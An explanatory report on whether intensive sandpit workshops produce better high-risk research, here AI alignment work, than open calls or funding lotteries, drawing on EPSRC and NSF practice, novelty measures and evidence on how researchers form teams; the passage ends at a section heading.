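# Do intensive matchmaking workshops yield better high-risk research than open grant calls?

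## What a funder is choosing between

Government agencies and private foundations that fund research mostly find projects by asking for written proposals and having experts rank them. The experts can only rank what researchers submit, so a funder who wants ideas that nobody has yet proposed may need another way to find them. Suppose such a funder has £3 million, enough for about twenty small projects, and wants high-risk research, meaning work that will probably miss its stated aim but would matter a great deal if it succeeded. The funder can choose among four methods.

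The open call is the familiar option. The funder invites written proposals from anyone eligible, and outside experts score and rank them (panel review) without the applicants coming together. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) puts the typical one-off panel at five to seven specialists, while the standing committees of large agencies can have 30 to 50 members.

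A sandpit, or ideas lab, is a workshop of several days in which selected researchers, mostly strangers, form teams, devise projects and compete for money that the funder has set aside in advance. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, created the format. Its guidance, *Sandpits*, describes a five-day residential event with 20 to 30 participants, a director, and mentors who can act as referees because they cannot receive any of the money. In its *Metascience sandpit* call, EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, offered up to £3 million in advance for whatever research came out of a four-day event in April 2026.

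Partial randomisation, or a funding lottery, keeps the expert reviewers but gives them less to decide. According to *The experimental research funder's handbook*, a guide from the Research on Research Institute, reviewers first reject the proposals that do not deserve funding. Then either all the remaining proposals go into a draw, or the panel funds the clear favourites and draws lots among the rest.

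Finally, the funder can let its own programme staff decide, with as much outside advice as they want. Staff can choose among submitted proposals or ask a researcher for a project. Actual schemes often mix methods. In the Experiment! scheme run by the Volkswagen Foundation, a large German private funder, staff with doctorates made a shortlist, a jury judged the shortlisted proposals without seeing the applicants' names, and from 2017 a lottery decided part of the selection.

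The funder cares about AI alignment, research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Plenty of alignment work looks like ordinary machine learning. A team might train a model on human ratings of its answers and measure how often it then follows instructions, and a reviewer can judge that plan against similar earlier experiments. Other work is speculative because it has no agreed method or early results. A researcher might want to develop a mathematical theory of which goals a system will pick up in training, or an argument that a system much more capable than its overseers will still let them correct it. A reviewer of such a proposal has no track record for the approach, and may doubt that the question is the right one.

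### Creating ideas and choosing among them

A funding method can affect which ideas and teams form, which of them get money, and how well the funded researchers do the work.

A sandpit mainly affects how ideas are created. EPSRC tells applicants that they need no prior knowledge of the problem area. Nobody fixes the outcome beforehand, so the week may end in one large project, several smaller ones, or only a feasibility study and some visits abroad. EPSRC says the wider programme that includes sandpits aims for research that would be "difficult to conceive under normal circumstances". The director and mentors also watch the projects develop and recommend which to fund (real-time review), but these projects are supposed to originate during the week.

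Drawing lots changes only how a funder chooses among the proposals it receives. If 200 proposals arrive and none contains a new idea, a lottery will not produce one. Applicants who know that a lottery will be used might write differently, though, and *The experimental research funder's handbook* records a worry that they will put in less effort.

An open call is also mostly a way of choosing among proposals, although its terms have some influence on what people write. Boudreau and colleagues designed one at a medical school with that influence in mind. They named a disease area, did not mention the existing literature, asked for short proposals from individuals, and offered $2,500 to each of the top 12. They received 150 proposals. Nobody knows how many of those ideas predated the call, and the same is true of most open calls.

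How well researchers carry out a project depends on money, time and supervision, which a funder can provide under any of the four methods. Sandpits already include some supervision, because the director continues to advise and monitor the projects afterwards. But a team that first met at the sandpit is at a disadvantage because its members have never finished a project together.

The distinction determines what the funder needs to fix. If panels are rejecting good unconventional ideas, the problem is selection, and a residential workshop is an expensive way to solve it. But changing the selection rule will do very little if nobody is having such ideas, or if the people who could come up with them together have never met.

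### The average project and the best one

Before asking which method gives better research, the funder has to say what "better" means. It could mean the average quality of the funded projects or the quality of the best one. The method that does better on one measure can do worse on the other, as a small calculation shows.

A funder might be choosing between two portfolios of 20 projects each, with quality normally distributed on some agreed scale. Portfolio A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Portfolio B has a lower mean, 4.5, but a standard deviation of 3. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the best project is therefore about 6.9 in A (5 + 1.87 × 1) and about 10.1 in B (4.5 + 1.87 × 3).

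| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Expected best of 20 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Expected number of projects above 8 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| Expected number of projects below 2 | 0.03 | 4.0 |

A funder who looks at averages prefers A, while one who looks at the best result prefers B by a wide margin and must accept about four projects that go badly. The right choice depends on how results add up. The average matters more when many modest contributions accumulate, as in building a large dataset. But if one success would justify the whole programme, the best result matters more, because each failed project loses only its grant. Speculative alignment research seems closer to this second case, because one workable method for keeping very capable systems under control would be worth more than twenty competent papers.

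Still, B wins because its projects vary much more in quality. With a mean of 4.5, it needs a standard deviation of at least about 1.27 for its expected best project to beat A's. The calculation also treats the projects as independent, but projects from the same sandpit share a director, a set of mentors and a week of conversation, so they may succeed or fail together. If the quality of any two projects in B had a correlation of 0.5, B's expected best would drop from 10.1 to about 8.5, halving its lead over A.

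### Measuring novelty

The funder may also want novelty itself, perhaps because it is visible long before anyone knows whether a project has worked. Novelty is how far a project's combination of ideas departs from existing work, so every measure of it compares the project with some set of earlier work.

Keywords make the comparison possible even before a proposal has results. Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to label proposals with terms from the US National Library of Medicine's standard medical vocabulary. They then calculated the share of each proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science publications. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If six are new, the share is 9%.

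Measures of novelty based on a paper's references use the cited journals as stand-ins for fields. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) searched 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs with little in common. Only 11% of the articles had at least one such pair. A related measure by Brian Uzzi and colleagues compares how often a paper's pairs of journals are cited together with how often they would be by chance.

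Newer measures of novelty use the text. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. A paper counts as novel if its list differs greatly from that of the most similar earlier paper. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, applied this method to papers published since 1901 and also counted the words and phrases that nobody had used before. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, similarly compared the topics in each grant's summary with those of grants from the previous two years.

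The measures do not agree very well. Arts and colleagues found low correlations between the text-based and reference-based ones. They also matched 584 papers behind Nobel Prizes with ordinary papers from the same journal, year and subfield. Counting new phrases distinguished the two groups best. In regressions that controlled for factors such as text length, neither the distance between texts nor either of the reference-based measures distinguished them. Nobel papers are an odd test because they are influential as well as new, but these results are not encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a single score. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) concludes that peer review is the only method generally accepted across disciplines.

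Peer review also has a problem here, because reviewers' novelty ratings can closely track whether a paper is accepted. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate novelty separately from their overall verdict. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected the papers with the highest and lowest novelty ratings on which reviewers agreed. Whether a paper was in the high or low group correctly predicted the accept-or-reject decision for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97% on empirical novelty. Reviewers may reject papers for lack of novelty, or they may call papers they dislike unoriginal, and the ratings don't show which.

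A competition that ended in 2026 tried to reduce the effect of individual raters' quirks by having more than 41,000 experts rate 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams built tools to predict the ratings. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot...*, reports that the winner was an AI system that reads a paper's full text and references. Funders, though, see something closer to a bare research idea than a finished paper. For such ideas, Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that AI judges agreed only weakly with scientists, and that a model trained on scientists' ratings did considerably better.

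Evaluators keep using citations because they are easier to count than any of this. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, objects that citations take years to build up and reflect a paper's use more than its novelty. The delay is a particular problem for risky work. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited 1% of their field in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. After 14 years their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) follows papers for longer and finds that the citation curves of conventional papers flatten within a decade while those of novel papers keep climbing. Citations also miss some of the credit, since Arts and colleagues found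 that only a small minority of the papers that reuse a new idea cite the paper that introduced it. So an evaluation that counts citations three years after a sandpit will tend to favour whichever method funded the more conventional work.

The citation data also offer a rough check on portfolios A and B. Wang and colleagues estimate that the dispersion of citations is 15% higher for highly novel papers than for non-novel ones. Dispersion in their statistical model is not quite a standard deviation, but if B's spread exceeded A's by only 15%, B's expected best project would score about 6.6, and A would have both the higher average and the better expected best project. Novelty does seem to widen the spread of outcomes, but the funder should not assume that it does so enough to make up for a lower average.

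### What the method itself adds

Even if a sandpit's projects turn out well on the chosen measure, the funder still needs to know how much of that would have happened anyway. The part that would not have happened is the method's additionality. EPSRC claims additionality when it credits its approaches with outcomes that "might otherwise not have been achieved". Testing such a claim requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people and money would have produced without the workshop. If a sandpit funds six projects and two of the teams would have met at a conference and won a grant regardless, at most four are additional. Even four overstates the gain, because the participants would have done something else with the week and the funder something else with the money.

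The effect of a sandpit is hard to estimate because its participants are selected partly for originality. EPSRC looks for creativity and willingness to take risks, and one of its formal criteria is the ability to develop highly original research ideas. The University of Glasgow's *The Sandpit Experience*, a participant's account, describes an application form that asked about teamwork and other soft skills instead of specialist knowledge, and instructions suggesting that psychologists would help with the selection. For example, independent judges might rate the originality of sandpit projects at 7 on average and open-call projects at 5. If the sandpit participants would also have averaged 7 with the same money but no workshop, the whole gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who was chosen. If they would have averaged 6, the workshop accounts for half the gap.

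A common remedy is matching, in which evaluators compare participants with outsiders of the same field, seniority and publication record. *The experimental research funder's handbook* explains that this works only if the two groups do not differ systematically in unrecorded traits, such as motivation. That assumption looks doubtful for a sandpit, because the organisers deliberately select for traits that a publication list doesn't show. Choosing at random among equally suitable applicants would remove the problem.

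Selection can also bias the study of novelty. Zhuang and Acuna estimate that papers from a completely novel US National Science Foundation grant receive about 76 citations, compared with 29 for a completely incremental one. But their data include only funded grants. If panels are harder on novel proposals, the ones they fund may be unusually good, and a funder that accepted novel proposals more readily might see far fewer citations.

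Selection can still be useful to the funder. If sandpits get their results mainly by choosing creative people, then the application form is the valuable part, and the funder could save money by using it to award grants without the residential week.

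## How to run a sandpit, from the call for participants to the funding decision

EPSRC devised the sandpit for a programme called the IDEAS Factory. Knowinnovation, a company that helped with the early design, has since run dozens of these workshops. In CRA's *Ideas Lab* (2014), an article from the US Computing Research Association, the company dates the sandpit to 2003. EPSRC's *The Ideas Experience* (2021), a brochure about the programme, gives 2004. Perhaps EPSRC designed the format in one year and launched it in the next.

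The method reached the United States after EPSRC contacted the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the summer of 2007, according to the NASA briefing *Ideas Lab* (Voytek, 2018). In 2009 the two agencies held a joint sandpit on synthetic biology, which tries to build biological components and whole cells. NSF has since run its own sandpits under the name Ideas Lab, on topics from photosynthesis to the tree of life.

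### The problem and the money

The funder begins by choosing a problem. Some of EPSRC's early sandpits addressed a single practical issue, such as gun crime or cargo screening, and brought in people who dealt with it at work. EPSRC also uses the format to start work in an emerging field or revive an old one. A narrow problem gives strangers from different disciplines something concrete to discuss. Broadening it leaves more room for ideas the funder did not foresee, but the group will then spend more of its week agreeing on a goal.

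The wording of the call also determines how much risk the projects can take. NSF's *Chapter II*, part of the agency's rules for proposals, describes Ideas Lab projects as typically high-risk and high-impact. For its metascience sandpit, however, UKRI wanted indicators that funders could readily use after 12 months of work, and it would not support exploratory, open-ended projects. UKRI's *Future data services sandpit*, a call for an event in October 2026, required every project to improve an existing data service. A funder that wants high-risk research therefore has to ask for it in the call, because a workshop of strangers can just as easily produce useful, cautious work.

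Next, the funder sets money aside before anyone applies. For a 2024 event on personalised engineering education, NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2023) offered $3 million, enough for three awards of up to $1 million. The money gives busy people a reason to set aside the time, and it lets the funder decide quickly. But the funder may feel obliged to spend it even if the week goes badly. NSF guards against this by allowing its programme officers to invite no projects to the next stage.

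EPSRC has its directors start about six months before the five-day event, finding mentors and making sure the call reaches people with the right skills. Preparation can take much longer. In Fundermental's *playing in sand* (2015), a university research manager describes spending 19 months on a three-day sandpit for the universities of Kent, Essex and East Anglia, which had to agree on a format, a topic, a venue, a budget and the participants. A foundation with one decision-maker should need less time.

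### The application to attend

People apply to a sandpit as individuals and write very little. NSF's 2023 call did not allow applicants to name collaborators, and its seven questions had a combined limit of 950 words. Two questions covered the applicant's background and possible contribution. The other five, at 100 words each, were mostly about temperament. For example, NSF asked how applicants deal with conflict when adapting their ideas to a group's, and how they would cope with several days of inventing new approaches with people they might not know. It told applicants these answers would help it judge their suitability independently of their research record.

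Funders have sometimes brought in psychologists to help read the answers. For the 2009 joint sandpit, NSF (2008) announced a selection panel of the directors, the mentors and an occupational psychologist. In the NSF–NASA procedure that Voytek describes, a psychologist advises a panel of experts, and programme officers make the choice. Temperament deserves some attention in a sandpit, though not in an open call, because one domineering participant can spoil the week for everyone. But applicants' 100-word descriptions of their own creativity are weak evidence of how creative they are.

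Some recent calls put more weight on expertise. For a June 2026 sandpit on AI-supported research with social science data, UKRI's *Expression of interest* listed expertise and research interests as criteria, and mentioned collaboration only as a kind of experience. Applicants also had to hold UKRI funding already. That rule brings in people who know the system but excludes newcomers, which is a serious drawback if the funder wants ideas that established researchers have not had.

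The funder then has to choose a mix of people, not just the highest-scoring applicants. UKRI balanced its metascience sandpit by discipline, career stage, geography and type of organisation. It allowed at most ten people from outside the UK in a group of up to 35, and at most 20% from business, charities or government.

A group of 25 participants contains 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 / 2), and a group of 40, about the size of the data services sandpit, contains 780. The larger group offers more combinations but much less time to explore each one.

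### Who does what

EPSRC divides the running of a sandpit among four roles. The director, who comes from a university or business, sets the direction and keeps the group on its topic. The mentors are subject experts who help select the participants and judge the projects. Stakeholders, such as officials, charity workers or people from industry, explain the problem from experience. Facilitators design the activities and rearrange the timetable when something isn't working.

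The funder's own staff can direct the sandpit instead of an outsider. The UK Metascience Unit led the metascience sandpit itself, and two NSF programme directors co-directed the 2009 event. Staff know the budget and the rules, but an outside director may have more standing with the participants. The director appoints the mentors and helps pick everyone else, so the choice of director has a large influence on what gets funded in a field where researchers disagree about which questions are worth asking.

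EPSRC does not allow the director and mentors to receive any of the money. NSF goes further by also forbidding its panellists to collaborate on the projects in any other way, and by appointing one panel to choose participants and another to assess their ideas. These rules make favouritism harder, but in a small field the same people are often best qualified both to judge the projects and to carry them out, and the rules prevent them from doing both. UKRI relaxed the rule for its sandpit on AI and social science data by letting mentors join a team afterwards, though not lead an application. This was easier to justify because a separate panel would assess the applications.

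### From Monday to Friday

Knowinnovation describes a typical week in its account of an Ideas Lab in Atlanta, where 29 people competed for $3–5 million for research on teaching and learning with large data sets. Participants spend most of Monday getting to know one another. On Tuesday they listen to experts and stakeholders, and try to restate the problem to suggest new questions. Groups sometimes don't begin to form until the middle of Wednesday. By that evening they have very rough proposals, and they keep splitting and re-forming for the next two days. On Thursday they present their thinking several times and criticise one another's projects. On Friday morning they give their final pitches, which last ten minutes each.

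Some of the activities are unrelated to the topic. EPSRC suggests building structures out of pebbles, drawing cartoon strips or spending an evening learning a musical instrument. In her University of Glasgow account of a January 2015 sandpit on water, energy and food, Marian Scott describes spending Wednesday afternoon in a photography competition. From Thursday, the teams pitched repeatedly, usually without slides, and received lists of strengths and weaknesses. They then submitted a short document and faced a large panel on Friday morning.

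On this timetable a team has about two days to turn a rough idea into a project that may cost a million pounds. The slow start is deliberate. If teams formed on Monday, people would probably pitch the projects they had brought with them, and NSF tells participants that the event is not for discussing well-developed unpublished ideas. The schedule disadvantages work that needs a calculation, a literature search or a small trial before anyone can tell whether it makes sense, because two crowded days leave little time for these.

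### Judging the projects

EPSRC has changed who judges the ideas. In its brochure, whose dated examples run from 2005 to 2007, the participants review the ideas and make the final funding decision. Under its current guidance, the group's feedback still counts towards the ranking, but the director and mentors make the recommendation. Participants know the projects well, but each also has money at stake. NSF typically has participants and panellists comment anonymously while the projects develop. The panel then writes a consensus report, and programme officers decide within 7 to 14 days which teams to invite to submit full proposals.

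Real-time review gives teams a chance to fix flaws before the funding decision. If a mentor points out a flaw in the morning, the team may have fixed it by evening, whereas a reviewer of a written proposal can usually only mark it down. Real-time review should help unfamiliar ideas most, because their authors can answer objections based on misunderstandings.

The same closeness makes the mentors less independent. By Friday they are judging work they helped to shape, and although they have no financial interest in it, they may well be attached to their own suggestions. They also know which participants they liked. A funder could add one or two judges who see only the final pitches. Those judges would be more detached but would know about as little of each idea's history as an ordinary panel does.

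Successful teams still have to write a formal application. NSF gives them up to two months, and in its 2023 call it asked for the usual project description of up to 15 pages. Programme officers, members of the Ideas Lab panel and outside reviewers may all assess the application, so an invitation to apply does not guarantee funding. UKRI's process is lighter. It made funding for the metascience projects conditional on a full proposal that accurately represented the project and team from the sandpit. At UKRI's *NMIP sandpit* on digital methods in materials research, planned for early 2027, the director and mentors will check that each application still matches the pitch.

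A second full review after the sandpit can catch bad costings and impractical plans, but it can also send an unconventional project back to the kind of panel that the funder ran the sandpit to avoid.

### Three formats from 2026

Funders still run residential sandpits over several days, and the materials event will last three to five. But they now also use the word "sandpit" for much shorter meetings. UKRI's *Sandpit* on the market for flexible electricity use lasted a single day in April 2026, with assessment the same day. The table compares three other formats from 2026. SPRITE+ and CRANE, two EPSRC-funded research networks on digital trust and cybersecurity, ran the third.

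| | Metascience | AI and social science data | SPRITE+ and CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–16, 21 and 23 April | 23–24 June | 3, 10–11 and 17 June, 1 July |
| In person | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Online | 2 days | None | 3 afternoons |
| Total money | Up to £3 million | Up to £875,000 | Up to £224,000 |
| Projects | Number not fixed | About 4, up to £230,000 each | Up to 4 |

The metascience sandpit is the closest to the original. Teams pitched on the last day and the mentors recommended which to fund. Participants had four clear days between the meeting in Swindon and the first online day to read, check a data set or ask a colleague whether an idea was new. The break also meant they went back to their ordinary jobs halfway through. UKRI opened applications on 20 January and wanted projects to start by 1 September, so the whole process took a little over seven months.

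The event on AI and social science data was called a sandpit, but it was mainly a matchmaking event (a meeting that assigns researchers to talk to one another so that new teams form) followed by a small competition open only to those invited. Participants had two days in Manchester to form teams and develop "high level ideas". Those UKRI invited to apply then had until 14 October, 16 weeks after the event, to submit. They could add collaborators who had not attended, and a panel would judge the applications independently. Even if the four funded projects turn out well, it will be hard to say how much the two days contributed.

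SPRITE+ and CRANE spread their sandpit over four weeks, with only 21.5 hours timetabled, but the organisers expected participants to keep developing their ideas between sessions. If they fund four projects, the average grant will be £56,000, enough for a feasibility study or a demonstrator. Grants of this size have some merit for high-risk research, because a team that has just met can find out whether its idea is hopeless, and whether its members can work together, before anyone commits a million pounds.

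### What it costs in time

A sandpit looks extravagant because 25 people spend five days each on it, a total of 125 person-days, not counting staff and mentors. Shorter formats don't necessarily reduce the total. The metascience sandpit, with 35 participants for four days, would have used 140 person-days.

An open call takes up the time of many applicants who never meet. If 300 researchers applied, they would use the same 125 person-days by spending just over three hours each, but a full research proposal takes longer than that. In the invited competition after the AI and social science sandpit, the sections with stated word limits allow about 7,700 words, on top of costings and letters of support. Writing that much in five days would mean more than 1,500 words a day. Twenty person-days seems possible if several colleagues contribute.

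A fair comparison has to include the other time each process takes. For the open call, we assume that three reviewers spend half a day on each application. For the sandpit, we assume that the same 300 people apply and each spend half a day on the form (150 days), and that three people read each form for ten minutes (20 days). The sandpit also needs 12 mentors, facilitators and staff for the week (60 days), 30 days of preparation, and full proposals from six winning teams. All of these numbers are guesses, and the table varies the one that matters most.

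| Days to write a full application | Open call, person-days | Sandpit, person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,050 | 397 |
| 5 | 1,950 | 415 |
| 10 | 3,450 | 445 |
| 20 | 6,450 | 505 |

The sandpit takes fewer person-days than the open call in every row. At ten days per application, the open call takes nearly eight times as many. With 100 applicants instead of 300, and five days per application, the open call would take 650 person-days and the sandpit about 300.

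However, most of the saving comes from asking the great majority of applicants for a short form instead of a full proposal, which an open call can do too. Suppose the funder asks 300 people for an outline that takes half a day, has three people read each one for ten minutes, and invites 20 full proposals that take ten days each and are reviewed as before. The total is 400 person-days, slightly less than the sandpit's 445. If the outlines take a full day, it rises to 550. Saving time is therefore a reason to run a sandpit only if the alternative is a call that demands full proposals from everyone. The 125 person-days shouldn't deter a funder either.

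A sandpit requires participants to be free on particular days, which is impossible for some people who could write an open-call application at night or between classes.

### Who cannot attend

EPSRC requires participants to stay for the whole sandpit, because the group's dynamics and the continual evaluation depend on everyone being there. Having to live on site for a week excludes many parents of young children and many people who care for relatives, as well as anyone whose employer will not release them.

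UKRI's equality assessments list further barriers that staff expected. UKRI (2024) noted that childcare might affect who could take part in a sandpit on data. For the event on AI and social science data, UKRI (2026) considered pregnancy and clashes with religious holidays. For the data services sandpit, UKRI (2026) noted that some people with neurological disabilities may find it hard to concentrate, and that disabled participants may find it difficult to travel to the venue. The assessments do not show how many people stayed away because of these barriers.

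The usual remedy is to shorten the part that people must attend in person. UKRI limited it to two days at the 2024 data sandpit and to one day out of four at the data services sandpit. It kept all five days of a sandpit on reservoir computing, a machine-learning technique, but moved some of them online, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2025). UKRI also offered to pay for extra childcare or other care during the data services sandpit where employers cannot help. It said pregnant participants could leave the AI and social science sandpit when they needed to. It promises to publish dates early so that people can ask for adjustments.

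Online days help people who cannot travel. They are less help to someone who struggles to concentrate through long group sessions, and no help to someone who is teaching on one of the dates, because attendance at every session is usually still compulsory. Spreading the event out can make scheduling harder. Participants in the SPRITE+ and CRANE sandpit, for example, had to be free on five particular days over four weeks. Online days also isolate participants less from their daily routine, and EPSRC and NSF both regard that isolation as part of the method.

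Knowinnovation accepts that not every academic can perform well in such an intense setting, which people have compared to *Dragons' Den*, the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. One participant in the Atlanta event, who described herself as shy, said the process had drawn out her ideas comfortably, but the company that ran the event selected the quote.

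## Whether bringing researchers together creates new teams

A sandpit takes people away from their work and families for a week so that strangers will form teams, but people with compatible interests might have found each other anyway. The best evidence on whether organised meetings make a difference comes from a 90-minute experiment at Harvard and a series of three-day conferences where an algorithm assigns conversation partners.

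### The Harvard experiment

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment built into a grant competition at Harvard Medical School. Harvard offered up to $800,000, mostly in grants of $50,000, for ideas on using advanced medical imaging to meet clinical needs. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012, and 402 people took part.

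The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four rooms each evening, with 28 to 43 people in a room. Every participant had a poster describing a research idea. For 45 minutes half the room stood beside their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three evenings, so the advantage of sharing a room was the chance to talk rather than better written information.

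Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who had attended on the same evening but in different rooms. The chance of a joint application therefore rose from about 0.16% to 0.28%, which Boudreau and colleagues report as a 75% increase. At the lower rate, the same-room pairs would have produced about 11 joint applications, so the reported increase comes from only about eight additional applications.

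The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase. This is hard to reconcile with the regression table. The basic estimate there is significant only at the 10% level, so its 95% interval should include zero. The printed estimate and standard error (0.12 and 0.07 percentage points) imply an interval from about −11% to 161%. Sharing a room probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

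The increase is also small in absolute terms. In a group of 25, which has 300 possible pairs, a rise of 0.12 percentage points would increase the expected number of joint applications from 0.48 to 0.84. An organiser would have to run about three of these 90-minute evening sessions to get one extra application.

Sharing a room seems to have increased joint applications only among pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. The breakdown of joint applicants implies that 1.3% of same-area pairs who shared a room applied together, compared with 0.4% of those who did not, though the paper's text gives 0.94% and 0.35%. Among pairs from different areas, the figure was 0.14% either way. These percentages come from very few applications, but they are discouraging for sandpits, which exist largely to connect people from different fields.

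### Why five days might do more

The Harvard participants had very little contact. Someone walking around a room with 17 posters had less than three minutes for each. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) analysed data from electronic badges that recorded face-to-face contact at the same symposium. Their estimates imply that sharing a room made two people only about 13 percentage points more likely to talk for at least a minute.

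If those conversations account for the whole effect, each one raised the chance of a joint application by about 0.9 percentage points (0.12 / 0.13). A week in which all 300 pairs talked at least once would then add almost three joint applications, not 0.36. This estimate is rough because the badge data cover only 306 participants. It also assumes short conversations, whereas people at a sandpit talk for hours, criticise one another's ideas and work on them together.

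Harvard's applicants also didn't have to team up with anyone they met. The rules required at least two people on each application, but 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended, so most applicants had evidently found a partner elsewhere. Sandpit participants compete in teams formed from those attending, so a sandpit will produce teams almost regardless of how well the conversations go.

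### The same people six years later

Lane and colleagues tracked the papers that participants published from 2013 to 2018, comparing 15,817 pairs of participants who attended on the same evening. On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers two people wrote together, how often they cited each other, or how many of each other's subject keywords they adopted.

Lane and colleagues then asked whether the result depended on how much two people's clinical areas overlapped. They used the random room assignments to estimate the effect of conversation itself, because people choose whom to talk to and simply comparing those who talked with those who did not would be misleading.

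| Overlap in clinical area | Share of pairs | Effect of talking on joint papers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | About 0.06, no clear effect |
| Partial | 1.9% | 1.17 more (95% interval −0.21 to 2.56) |
| Complete | 12.6% | 0.98 fewer (95% interval −1.73 to −0.24) |

The evidence that a chance meeting works best between people who have something in common but not too much is thin. Only about 300 pairs had partial overlap, and they did so because a few people had proposed ideas that spanned two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology. The interval for the estimated effect on those pairs includes zero. The effect sizes are also doubtful, because the same method predicts that two people from the same area who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible.

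The results for keywords were similar, though. Among pairs whose earlier papers shared between 3 and 11 keywords, conversation raised the share of a researcher's later keywords that were picked up from the other, from 4.1% to 7.7%. It made little difference to pairs who shared more than 11.

The two Harvard studies appear to conflict. The pairs who applied together within weeks were from the same clinical area, but over six years, same-area pairs who had talked wrote fewer papers together than those who had not. Lane and colleagues suggest that people facing a deadline choose partners who are easy to understand, while partnerships between fields take longer to develop. If that is right, a sandpit's Friday deadline discourages the unusual combinations the funder wants.

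### Assigned conversations at Scialog

The Scialog conferences are much closer to sandpits. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American non-profit funder, has run them since 2010. Each one brings together about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior facilitators for three days on a theme such as energy storage. Participants talk in groups of eight to ten and in groups of three or four. At the end they form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money. A typical conference leads to 20 to 35 proposals, of which RCSA funds five to eight.

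Before the conference, participants rate how well they know each of the others. An algorithm then searches for a schedule of groups that mixes disciplines, methods and genders, separates people with professional ties, and avoids putting the same people together repeatedly. Many schedules score almost equally well, and the organisers choose one of them.

In *Dynamics of social interaction*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2022) studied the first conference in each of four series, with 4,897 possible pairs of participants in all. They measured contact as the time two people spent in the same session divided by the size of the group, so half an hour in a group of four counts for slightly more than 75 minutes in a group of 12. Pairs who went on to write a proposal together had 63% more contact than pairs who did not.

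That gap could mean that the algorithm grouped people who would have teamed up anyway. To check, the researchers generated 2,500 other schedules that the organisers of one conference could have used. In more than 99% of these, the eventual teammates would have had less contact than they did, and the only exceptions were schedules that kept the small groups unchanged.

The researchers looked at pairs who had not known each other beforehand. Of the pairs who shared a small group, 15% ended up on the same team (95% interval 10% to 21%), compared with 1.7% (0.85% to 2.8%) of those who did not share a group but would have under one of the other schedules. A group of four contains six pairs, so these rates mean about 0.9 pairs of future teammates per group instead of 0.1. The effect is far larger than Harvard's, which makes sense given that participants had a real conversation and had to find partners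 by the end of the conference.

### A model of how teams form

Zajdela and colleagues also developed a mathematical model in which a conference acts like a chemical catalyst. P is the probability that two people will team up, and i is the intensity of their contact as a share of the maximum possible. In the simplest version, P changes over time as follows:

dP/dt = S × i × (1 − P) − W × (1 − i) × P

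The first term raises P during contact, at a rate that depends on S. The second lowers it when contact is weak or absent, at a rate that depends on W. If i stays constant, P settles where the terms balance, at S × i / (S × i + W × (1 − i)). For example, with S = 0.5, W = 1 and i = 0.5, P approaches one third.

The problem with this version is that people forget each other completely. Once two people separate, i is zero and P decays exponentially. If W is 1 per hour, P falls by 95% in three hours, so a good conversation on Monday would have almost no influence on the teams that form on Wednesday.

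The researchers' preferred version therefore adds memory. When two people are apart, P can rest at either of two stable values, a low one if they have barely met and a higher one if they have got to know each other. A barrier separates the two values. Contact lowers the barrier and, above a critical intensity, removes it. If P rises far enough before the session ends, it stays at the higher value, but if the conversation is too short or the group too large, P falls back to the low one.

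This version fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four conferences, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the researchers estimated the parameters separately for each conference and judged the fit on the same data, so they have not shown that the model can predict the teams at a new conference. At the astrophysics conference, it did only slightly better than a model based only on how well people already knew each other. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the astrophysicists knew each other much better than participants at the other three conferences did. Assigned groups may matter most among strangers, which would be a reason to use them at sandpits.

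Many teams have three members rather than two. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) compares 52 three-person teams from the same four conferences with the 113,908 other possible trios. In the paper's model, a trio with no assigned contact has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a team. Half an hour together in a group of three, or 90 minutes in a group of nine, multiplies the odds by 22, to about 1 in 900. The same amount of contact multiplies the odds by about 13 if all three pairs meet separately, and by 2.4 if just one pair meets.

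So it helps if all three people meet, though not necessarily at the same time. Zajdela and Landry say their results are not causal evidence. They probably also overstate the statistical certainty of their results, because each participant belongs to more than a thousand trios and the model appears to treat every trio as an independent observation.

### Meeting online

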